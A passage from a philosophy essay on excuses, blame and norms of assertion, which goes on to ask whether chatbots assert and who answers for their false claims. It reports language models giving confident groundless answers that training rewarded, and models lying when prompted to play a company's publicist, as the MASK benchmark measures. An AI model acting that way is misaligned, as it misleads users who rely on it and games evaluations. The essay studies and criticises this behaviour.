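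Heil discusses a case of Greco's that shows why this objection is serious. A mother who is becoming senile sends a great deal of money to an email scammer posing as a Nigerian prince. Her child does not blame her, but will check the next investment she recommends. *Epistemic blame as relationship modification* (Boult 2024) answers Smartt. Heil reports Boult's reason for treating such cases differently, which is that an excused failing does not show that the person has a bad attitude to her epistemic relationships. Heil doubts that this is the right test. He imagines Alfred, a soup kitchen volunteer whose overwhelming anxiety in crowds makes him disbelieve what the guests say they need. Alfred's mistakes reveal an unfounded distrust of other people, but his anxiety still excuses him.

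Heil concludes that lowering trust is not blame, though it often accompanies blame. He compares it to a measure in German criminal law that revokes the driving licence of someone likely to drive dangerously, whether or not he is culpable. That measure exists to prevent harm, and people likewise lower their trust in bad informants to keep unreliable beliefs from spreading. They should do so only if they expect further failures, and only for as long as the cause of those failures lasts.

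Heil's explanation fits speakers under pressure better than Boult's, because a hearer can apply it without first deciding whether the speaker was at fault. It does not settle whether Brown is right that people also get epistemically angry. A sceptic like Smartt can accept it too.

### A good excuse and a bad informant

These accounts let us separate four things that people often confuse when they say that a speaker was "at fault". The table applies them to several versions of the surveyor example.

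| The surveyor | Violation | Moral blame | Epistemic blame | Reason to rely on her next report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on a free afternoon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak |
| Trusts the forged report | Only if the norm requires truth or knowledge | No | No | Strong |
| Speaks on the telephone at gunpoint | Yes | No | No | None during the threat, strong after it |
| Has learned from years of rewards to see cracks as harmless | Yes | Little or none | Disputed | Weak until she retrains |

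Kauppinen would say that the last surveyor, whose firm quietly sent more work to people who reported fewer faults, has a moral excuse but no epistemic one. An epistemic excuse, in his sense, shows that someone is trustworthy despite a lapse, as when a famous logic professor has temporarily misled that person about an inference. People who grew up in a bizarre, isolated community may be blameless for their bad habits of thought, but Kauppinen thinks we should trust them very little.

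Brown would ask whether the surveyor could have known better. She compares two people who fall for the same fallacy, one with the training and ability to spot it and one with neither. It is fair to be angry only with the first. But a hearer should be equally wary of that argument from either of them.

A speaker's reliability can be assessed without deciding whether she is to blame, as two invented cases show. When a careful surveyor calls a roof safe at gunpoint, her report is as uninformative as that of a manager who calls every roof safe, but once the police have taken the gunman away, her reports are as reliable as they were before. Now suppose that years of rewards have led another surveyor to call 98% of sound roofs safe and 60% of unsound ones. If 80% of roofs are sound, her calling a roof safe raises the chance that it is sound to only about 87%, and her reports will be no more informative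 tomorrow.

So an excuse can clear a speaker and still give her hearers reason to doubt what she told them. When the first surveyor says "He had a gun", the family learns that her assurance about the roof was worthless, but they have no reason to doubt anything she said on other days. When the second explains how her firm trained her eye, she gives every past client a reason to doubt her, and the better her explanation accounts for her mistakes, the more mistakes they should expect to find.

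Their distrust should be limited to the relevant topic, as Heil observes it usually is. The second surveyor may still be an excellent judge of damp. They can also help her while distrusting her. Her firm, for example, might have a colleague check her photographs of beams until her verdicts match his. Refusing to listen to her at all would be much worse. Kauppinen thinks that we treat exempt people this way, keeping no score of their credibility, and that doing it to anyone else without sufficient reason is a grave injustice.

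### What the speaker owes afterwards

Once the gunman has gone, the surveyor should retract what she said, so that nobody goes on treating it as her opinion. She should also correct it by telling the family that she has never inspected the roof. And she should warn the people who relied on her, including the grandmother the family has invited to stay. A note in the firm's files would retract the assertion, but it would not warn any of them.

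Someone who is not to blame for a harm may still owe something to the people affected. Boult gives an example in *Knowledge and Attributability*. Susan is driving around an obstacle course where the object is to run over life-like dummies. Sources she knows to be trustworthy have told her that there are no real people on the course, but somebody has sneaked in, and she runs him over and kills him. Boult thinks she is blameless but may owe the family an apology or some reparation because she caused the death. Doing nothing for them would reflect badly on her.

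Robert Audi, whom Boult quotes, says that a surgeon who loses a patient despite doing everything right should feel regret and explain what happened, but need not apologise. The two disagree about apologies, but neither thinks that a blameless person has nothing further to do. The surveyor has an even stronger reason to act than Susan, since the beam has not yet given way. The surveyor's excuse covers what she said at gunpoint, but not keeping quiet on Wednesday, when the gunman is in custody and the family is due to move in on Friday. The same applies to the surveyor with the forged report once she learns of the forgery.

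*Epistemic apologies* (Magnell and Dahl, 2026) suggests that an epistemic apology provides a basis for repair between someone who breaks an epistemic norm and the person she lets down. If so, how much the speaker has to do depends on what went wrong. "I'm sorry, he had a gun" may restore the family's trust immediately, but the surveyor who overlooks cracks cannot restore it by apologising, however sincerely. Brown says that someone who has believed badly should acknowledge the fault and take steps against repeating it, and this surveyor has more to do on the second. She needs to retrain and to go back through her old reports for families living under beams she misjudged. Her firm should pay for that work, since its rewards distorted her judgement.

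A speaker with a justification also has to correct what she said. The surveyor in the burning house was right to call the roof safe, but the father might remember her words the next day and climb up to look at the damage. The duty arises because people are relying on the claim, so it holds whether or not making the claim was wrong.

The two surveyors still have different obligations. The justified surveyor can say that she would do the same again. She has no fault to acknowledge or habit to change, and she may wait until everyone is off the roof to correct what she said, because her reason for saying it applies until then. If the threat merely excused the other surveyor, she has to concede that she should not have said what she did. There was never a good reason for the family to believe her, so she should tell them the truth as soon as she safely can.

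Believers have fewer defences than speakers. Brown notes that, on the standard view, practical and moral reasons cannot be weighed against epistemic ones, so a person can have an excuse for breaking a norm of belief but never a justification. The fire could justify the surveyor in saying that the roof was safe but, on this view, not in believing it.

### Whether the violation is the speaker's own

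Boult also uses Susan in an argument against the knowledge norm. He thinks she does not violate a moral norm by running over a real person, and so has nothing to be excused for.

Boult distinguishes three kinds of responsibility. A person is open to blame if resentment or a sanction would be appropriate. She is answerable if others can ask her to justify the values that her act expresses. The third kind, attributability, is weaker, and Boult takes it from David Shoemaker. An act is attributable to her if it expresses her values at all, and others may then judge her character by it or change how they deal with her. A father may be unable to give any reason for still caring about a son who has become a serial killer, but the caring is attributable to him, and people may think him loyal for it.

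Boult's argument against the knowledge norm then runs as follows:

1. If doing what a norm forbids is not attributable to someone, there is good but defeasible reason to doubt that she violated the norm.
2. Doing something is attributable to her only if she was in a position to know that she was doing it, or was at fault for not being in that position.
3. Dave, the brain in the vat, is not in a position to know that he is believing something he does not know, and he is not at fault for that.
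4. So there is good reason to doubt that Dave violated a norm, and the knowledge norm, which implies that he did, looks too strict.

Boult means the point to apply to assertion too. The surveyor with the forged report knew that she was calling the roof safe, but she could not have known that she was asserting something she did not know.

Defenders of the knowledge norm usually reply that such people have an excuse. This does not answer Boult, because an excuse explains only why blame would be unfair, and his argument does not start from the absence of blame, which he regards as weaker evidence. If a psychopath cannot recognise other people's claims on him, he may not be an appropriate target of resentment when he cheats an elderly woman out of her savings. But he still violates a moral norm, and his act is attributable to him in the weak sense that we can rightly call him callous for it.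 Defenders must therefore either explain how someone can violate a norm through something that is not attributable to her even in this sense, or reject one of Boult's first two premises.

Defenders have a promising example in Doreen, who was speeding but could not know it because her speedometer was faulty. Boult can answer that his first premise is defeasible, and that a published speed limit defeats it while nothing comparable does so for assertion. That will not persuade defenders who think assertion has strict rules, as driving does, and Boult says he does not expect to convince people who firmly believe that Susan broke a norm.

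The surveyor who overlooks cracks is in no position to know that she misjudges beams, so on Boult's second premise her unwarranted verdicts are not attributable to her. Yet her clients should certainly change how they deal with her, and Boult lists such changes among the responses that go with attributability. He could adopt Heil's view that the clients are only taking precautions. Otherwise he would have to accept that people can be responsible, in the weakest sense, for failings they could not have detected.

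None of this helps the surveyor at gunpoint deny that she violated the norm. She knew she had never been on the roof, and her assertion showed how she weighed her own life against the family's safety. She needs the excuse because the violation is attributable to her.

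## Language models trained by reward and told what to say

Suppose the surveyor's firm puts a chatbot on its website. The family types in the address and asks whether the roof is safe. The firm has no record of an inspection, but the chatbot outputs "The roof is safe," and the family moves in under the rotten beam.

A chatbot like this runs on a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. They usually then adjust it by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. A business that uses the model can add written instructions, called a prompt, such as "Reassure customers." Both a reward and an instruction may therefore have influenced the answer about the roof. The chatbot needs a defence only if it asserted something.

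### The case that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, give three reasons to take seriously the idea that chatbots make assertions. First, informing people is arguably part of a chatbot's function, and people keep using chatbots because the answers are informative often enough. Second, chatbots produce questions, warnings and stories as well as answers. A false sentence worries us in an answer but not in a story, which suggests that the answer presents something as true. Third, when a user challenges an answer, a chatbot can often produce reasons for it or a retraction, which a talking clock cannot do.

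Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) reports their "Whole Hog Thesis", on which ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent, on a par with humans, that can know, believe and desire things. It objects that we know how ChatGPT works, and that Cappelen and Dever do not explore what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be. In earlier work, Cappelen and Dever suggested that existing theories of assertion are too human-centred. Williams and Bayne reply that they have not developed the more general theory needed, or shown that it would be better.

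### Why a chatbot might be unable to assert

Many objections to the view that chatbots assert concern psychology. On Grice's account of communication, a speaker intends her hearer to believe something, to recognise this intention, and to form the belief partly because he recognises it. It is doubtful that chatbots have such intentions. But a defender of the view can reply that the family would learn just as much from a reliable chatbot as from a surveyor, whatever is going on inside it. Two recent arguments avoid this reply by starting from how people treat one another as speakers.

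Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold in *AI assertion* that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and that the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text fails the first requirement. A model that developers have adjusted for correctness may meet the first requirement but still fails the second.

Williams and Bayne explain that sanctions on this account require hearers to keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker to be sensitive to this, and the loss of credibility to be bad for the speaker. Users can track how reliable a chatbot is, and human feedback may make a model sensitive to their assessments. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that current chatbots are conscious or care about anything, so losing credibility is not bad for them. They imagine a thermometer with a button that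 people press when a reading is wrong. The thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself after enough presses, but pressing the button does not sanction it.

This fits Kauppinen's view of lost trust as a kind of sanction. If the family stops trusting the chatbot, the firm may lose customers, but the chatbot loses nothing. Schlangen (2025) similarly holds that a commitment exists only if breaking it can have consequences.

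Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, relies on respect instead of sanctions. A speaker has "discursive respect" for a hearer if she is disposed to give his goal in the conversation proper weight when she decides what to say, and to act accordingly. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present language models are incapable of discursive respect.
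3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Asserting something requires the ability to transmit knowledge in the way that fully successful assertions do.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari supports premise 2 by arguing that respect in a joint activity calls for respect in return, because otherwise one party takes advantage of the other. The father owes the surveyor an explanation or an apology if he walks off while she is answering his question, but he owes the chatbot nothing if he closes the browser while it is producing its answer. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot has nothing like discursive respect for him.

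This inference is open to doubt. We might owe a chatbot nothing simply because nothing we do can harm it, even if it reliably fits its answers to our questions. Almotahari replies that discursive respect by its nature creates an obligation to reciprocate. This protects premise 2 but makes the argument depend more on premise 5, and it is not obvious why only a speaker whom others can wrong should be able to pass on knowledge in the ordinary way. Almotahari answers that a hearer loses his reason to believe a speaker when he learns that she was indifferent to his question. This is true of the surveyor, but a chatbot's long record of accurate answers might give the family enough reason to believe it.

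Almotahari accepts that people can learn things from a reliable model, but compares this to learning from animals' signals. The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "assertion". Almotahari reserves it for one way of passing on knowledge, and allows that even very young children assert things in the everyday sense.

Williams and Bayne also use children as a comparison, but to defend an intermediate view. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today is neither clearly asserting something nor just making a noise. They call this proto-assertion and think chatbots are capable of it too. They cite an experiment by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on two of Meta's LLaMA models as evidence that models have states somewhat like beliefs. Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true, and they could make the models treat false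 statements as true by shifting that activity. Marsili proposes instead that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

If an assertion makes the speaker answerable for its truth, the chatbot did not fully assert that the roof was safe, because the family can demand nothing from it except more text. But its defence is then closer to exemption than to nullification. An employee who typed "The roof is safe" into the same chat window would have asserted it, so the chatbot's words and setting were adequate for assertion, and only the speaker was not. The family was right to expect an answer that somebody could take responsibility for.

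### Whether the firm or the developer asserts it

The firm is the obvious candidate for responsibility. Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that the ultimate responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Williams and Bayne describe his analogy, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to a shop for flour and the request she speaks is his.

Williams and Bayne raise two objections to treating chatbots as proxies. First, a proxy needs a principal, and nobody at the company that built a general-purpose chatbot helps compose its individual answers. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel describe a police department that endorses in advance whatever its AI system tells motorists about their fines, but most conversations with chatbots have no such endorsement. The second objection, which comes from Butlin and Viebahn, is a dilemma. If a chatbot is only a conduit,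 like someone reading out a script, the proxy view gives it the same status as a talking clock. If it has discretion to interpret what its principal thinks, it makes its own assertions about the principal's beliefs, and so needs the abilities that the proxy view was supposed to do without.

These objections are stronger against a general theory of chatbots than they are in the firm's case. By putting the chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions, the firm gave it a role that the audience understands, as Ludwig requires of a spokesperson. The firm did not choose the exact words, but neither does a company that lets its press officer answer questions freely. Nobody had inspected the roof, so the firm asserted something without warrant. A notice that answers may contain errors would do little to help the firm if it invites customers to ask about their own roofs.

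If the family had asked a general-purpose chatbot, we could hardly say that the developer told them the roof was safe. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks such cases leave a gap in responsibility, because a speaker owes the truth to the particular person she addresses, and here nobody seems to owe it to the family. He argues that we cannot make sense of these conversations without holding the chatbot itself responsible for what it says, so we must either broaden our concept of responsibility or accept that chatbots do not really speak. He prefers to broaden the concept.

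A broader concept would do little for the family, since the chatbot still could not inspect the roof or pay for a new beam. A developer can also be at fault for a machine's output without having asserted it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the legal scholar Eugene Volokh, who argues that a model's output can support a defamation claim even though no human composed it. He compares this defamation to harm from other machines, where courts have looked for human error in design or operation.

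### Whether the reward is an excuse

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) traces groundless answers to the rewards used in training. A model asked when a parcel will arrive may answer that it should take three to five business days, even though it has no access to shipping records. According to DeVilling, models produce such answers because the people who compare them prefer confident and complete ones and mark down "I don't know". DeVilling denies that models have beliefs or intentions, so on this account the answers are not deception. They are closer to what Frankfurt called bullshit, speech produced without concern for whether it is true. DeVilling concludes that the problem is "structural, not moral".

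Having been trained to please does not excuse the model. The surveyor who learned from years of rewards to see cracks as harmless has an excuse only because she was trying to judge beams correctly, and on DeVilling's own account the model was not trying to do anything that the rewards could have interfered with.

An exemption fits better. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication. It argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents, because they adapt to what users type but do not reflect on norms and change course accordingly. The exemption applies to true answers too. The chatbot deserves no blame for its guess, and it would deserve no credit if it had drawn its answer from a sound inspection report by Priya. People can still correct the system, as they can train a child.

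Developers are at fault for rewarding answers in a way that favours guesses and for releasing the resulting model to people who will rely on it. This fault is their own and does not pass to them from the model, which had none. "Structural, not moral" may be a fair description of the model, but not of the developers, who chose the structure.

Developers can plead lack of control. Löhr notes that lack of control is normally an excuse when there was no negligence, and he quotes an example from Andreas Matthias, who introduced the idea of responsibility gaps in 2004. A lift that learns from traffic in its building strands an executive on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. Similarly, no developer could have predicted this sentence about this roof, but one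 who knows that a model guesses can foresee that it will guess about something important, just as the surveyor who took £300 for unseen roofs could foresee where the habit would lead.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that the technology itself makes responsibility hard to assign, because a model's behaviour comes from an opaque combination of data and design, and because a program that predicts the next word appears to its users as a counsellor. The opacity does make it hard to explain why a model produced one answer and not another. But companies choose how to present their products, so responsibility for the appearance of a counsellor is easier to assign.

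The cause of an unsupported answer helps to show whose fault it is:

| Why the chatbot output "The roof is safe" | Closest human case | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| The firm's files contained an expert forgery | Surveyor with the forged report | The forger |
| The firm's prompt told it to reassure customers | Manager who says "Just tell them it's safe" | The firm |
| Training had rewarded confident guesses | Surveyor with a bonus for each "safe" verdict | The developer, and the firm if it did not test the chatbot |
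| The user asked for a guess | Game-show contestant | Nobody |

In the second row, the developer may share the fault if it sold a model that follows such instructions without safeguards, but the firm wrote the instruction and knew what its customers wanted to find out. In the third row, the bonus did not make the surveyor less to blame for guessing. Reward excuses the chatbot more only because the chatbot could not have refused it.

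### Tests that reward guessing

DeVilling offers no new data, and the paper's examples date from 2024 or earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more precise account of the incentive. They argue that models can be expected to make some errors even if their training text has no mistakes, because many facts follow no pattern they could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect a model trained only to predict text to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

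Later training could teach the model to output "I don't know" in such cases. But Kalai and his colleagues found that nearly all the ten influential tests they examined give no credit for that answer, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to build a model that guesses. They propose that tests penalise wrong answers and state in the question how confident a model must be before it answers.

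OpenAI published a comparison alongside the paper that shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. If only right answers count, o4-mini scores two points higher. If each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4. Both models date from 2025, so the figures are no guide to current systems, but they show that a developer can greatly reduce unsupported answers while giving up few correct ones. This makes it harder for developers to excuse unsupported answers as unavoidable.

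A model trained to abstain can still mislead users by how it words the answers it does give. DeVilling imagines a model that is 70% confident about each of 50 trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if every answer reads "The answer is X", a user cannot tell that 30% are wrong. DeVilling therefore proposes Φ, the ratio of the confidence that the wording expresses to the strength of the supporting evidence. A value near 1 means that the wording matches the evidence, and a much larger value means that it overstates the evidence. The ratio has no definite meaning until somebody puts wording and evidence on a common scale, and DeVilling presents it as an ideal, not a measure ready for use.

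### Which norm models expect speakers to follow

*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether language models represent assertion as having a norm. It uses Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." The study covers Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and 11 models from three families whose internal settings are public (Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4).

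The first tests used 200 propositions and a fictional speaker called Robin. The models mostly rated Moore's sentences as making less sense than ordinary ones and more sense than contradictions, as people do. When Robin read the first half of one of Moore's sentences from a worksheet and added the second half as her own comment, acceptance of the sentence rose by 53 percentage points on average if the models wrote out their reasoning first, and by 40 if they did not. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

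The researchers then asked each model how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 different situations. In the most revealing one, Robin has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe but believes that it isn't. A belief norm allows her to say that it is not safe, whereas Lackey's reasonable-belief norm allows her to say that it is. In almost every test, the models treated "It is not safe" as something Robin might say. Across all 12 situations, the answers from the Qwen, Gemma and Claude models fitted the belief norm better than the reasonable-belief norm. The K2 models' answers fitted both equally well when the models generated reasoning first.

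The language models were asked how *likely* Robin was to say something. People usually say what they believe, whether or not they should, so somebody who strongly favours the reasonable-belief norm could give the same answers. The answers therefore don't show that the models accept assertions made against the evidence. Kneer asked whether Carlos *should* name a gate on a mere hunch, and a fair comparison would ask the models whether Robin should say what she believes. Even then, the answers would show only how the models judge Robin, and a model that judges her strictly might still output groundless answers of its own.

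A second finding supports this caution. If the models interpreted a sentence by considering who would say it, their interpretations should match their predictions about speakers, but often they did not. The models rated some situations as ones in which Robin would never say Moore's sentence. When they generated reasoning first, they still accepted between 27% and 58% of these situations, depending on the model family, as the source of the sentence. In the earlier tests, more than 89% of the reasoning texts from the Qwen and Claude models mentioned Moore by name. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models recall a rule about such sentences and do not derive it from what assertion demands of a speaker. They acknowledge that larger commercial models may differ from the 12 tested, which are mostly small.

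### Honesty under instruction

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed *The MASK Benchmark* to test what models output when somebody tells them what to say, which the Moore's paradox study does not test. They first ask a model a question neutrally, several times and in different ways, to find out which answer it consistently gives. Then they put it under pressure, for example with a prompt that makes it a publicist for a company with something to hide. They count an answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's neutral answers. Many leading models of early 2025 often contradicted themselves under pressure, and larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

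The design usefully separates being wrong from changing an answer to suit an instruction. But it only shows how the model behaves, and calling the contradictions lies assumes that consistent neutral answers reveal a belief. Someone who accepts Marks and Tegmark's evidence of belief-like states may find that assumption reasonable, whereas DeVilling would reject it. Some of the prompts also give the model the role of a spokesperson. On Ludwig's account, a spokesperson is not lying when she recites her client's line to people who know her role. Whether users know that a chatbot has been prompted to play this role depends on what the company tells them.

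The test also detects dishonest answers better than groundless ones. A model with no settled answer about the roof has nothing to contradict, so it could output "The roof is safe" on the firm's instructions without the test counting this as a lie. To detect groundless answers, a researcher would have to give the model a file with no inspection report, instruct it to reassure customers, and count how often it outputs that nobody has looked at the roof.

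### Correcting the answer

If the family complains, the chatbot will probably output an apology. In one of DeVilling's examples, from October 2024, a user asks for the time in Tokyo and a commercial model replies that it is 3:47 p.m. When the user asks whether it is sure, it outputs an apology and an admission that it has no access to the current time. Löhr imagines a future assistant that outputs a promise to be more careful.

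Such an apology reaches only the person who complained. Unless somebody changes the system, the next family may get the same answer about their roof. The firm therefore has a duty to correct and warn, and so does the developer if the fault lies in the model.

The law may come to treat a failure to do this as a fault in itself. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a complaint alleging that Meta's Llama model generated the false claim that a man named Starbuck took part in the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021, and that Meta refused to correct the record. Volokh applies to such cases an established rule that a person who learns that something he posted online is defamatory, and leaves it up, can be liable for continuing to publish it. The surveyor's firm might be excused for the first false answer if it had tested the chatbot carefully, but once the family has complained, the firm can no longer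 say it did not know about the error.
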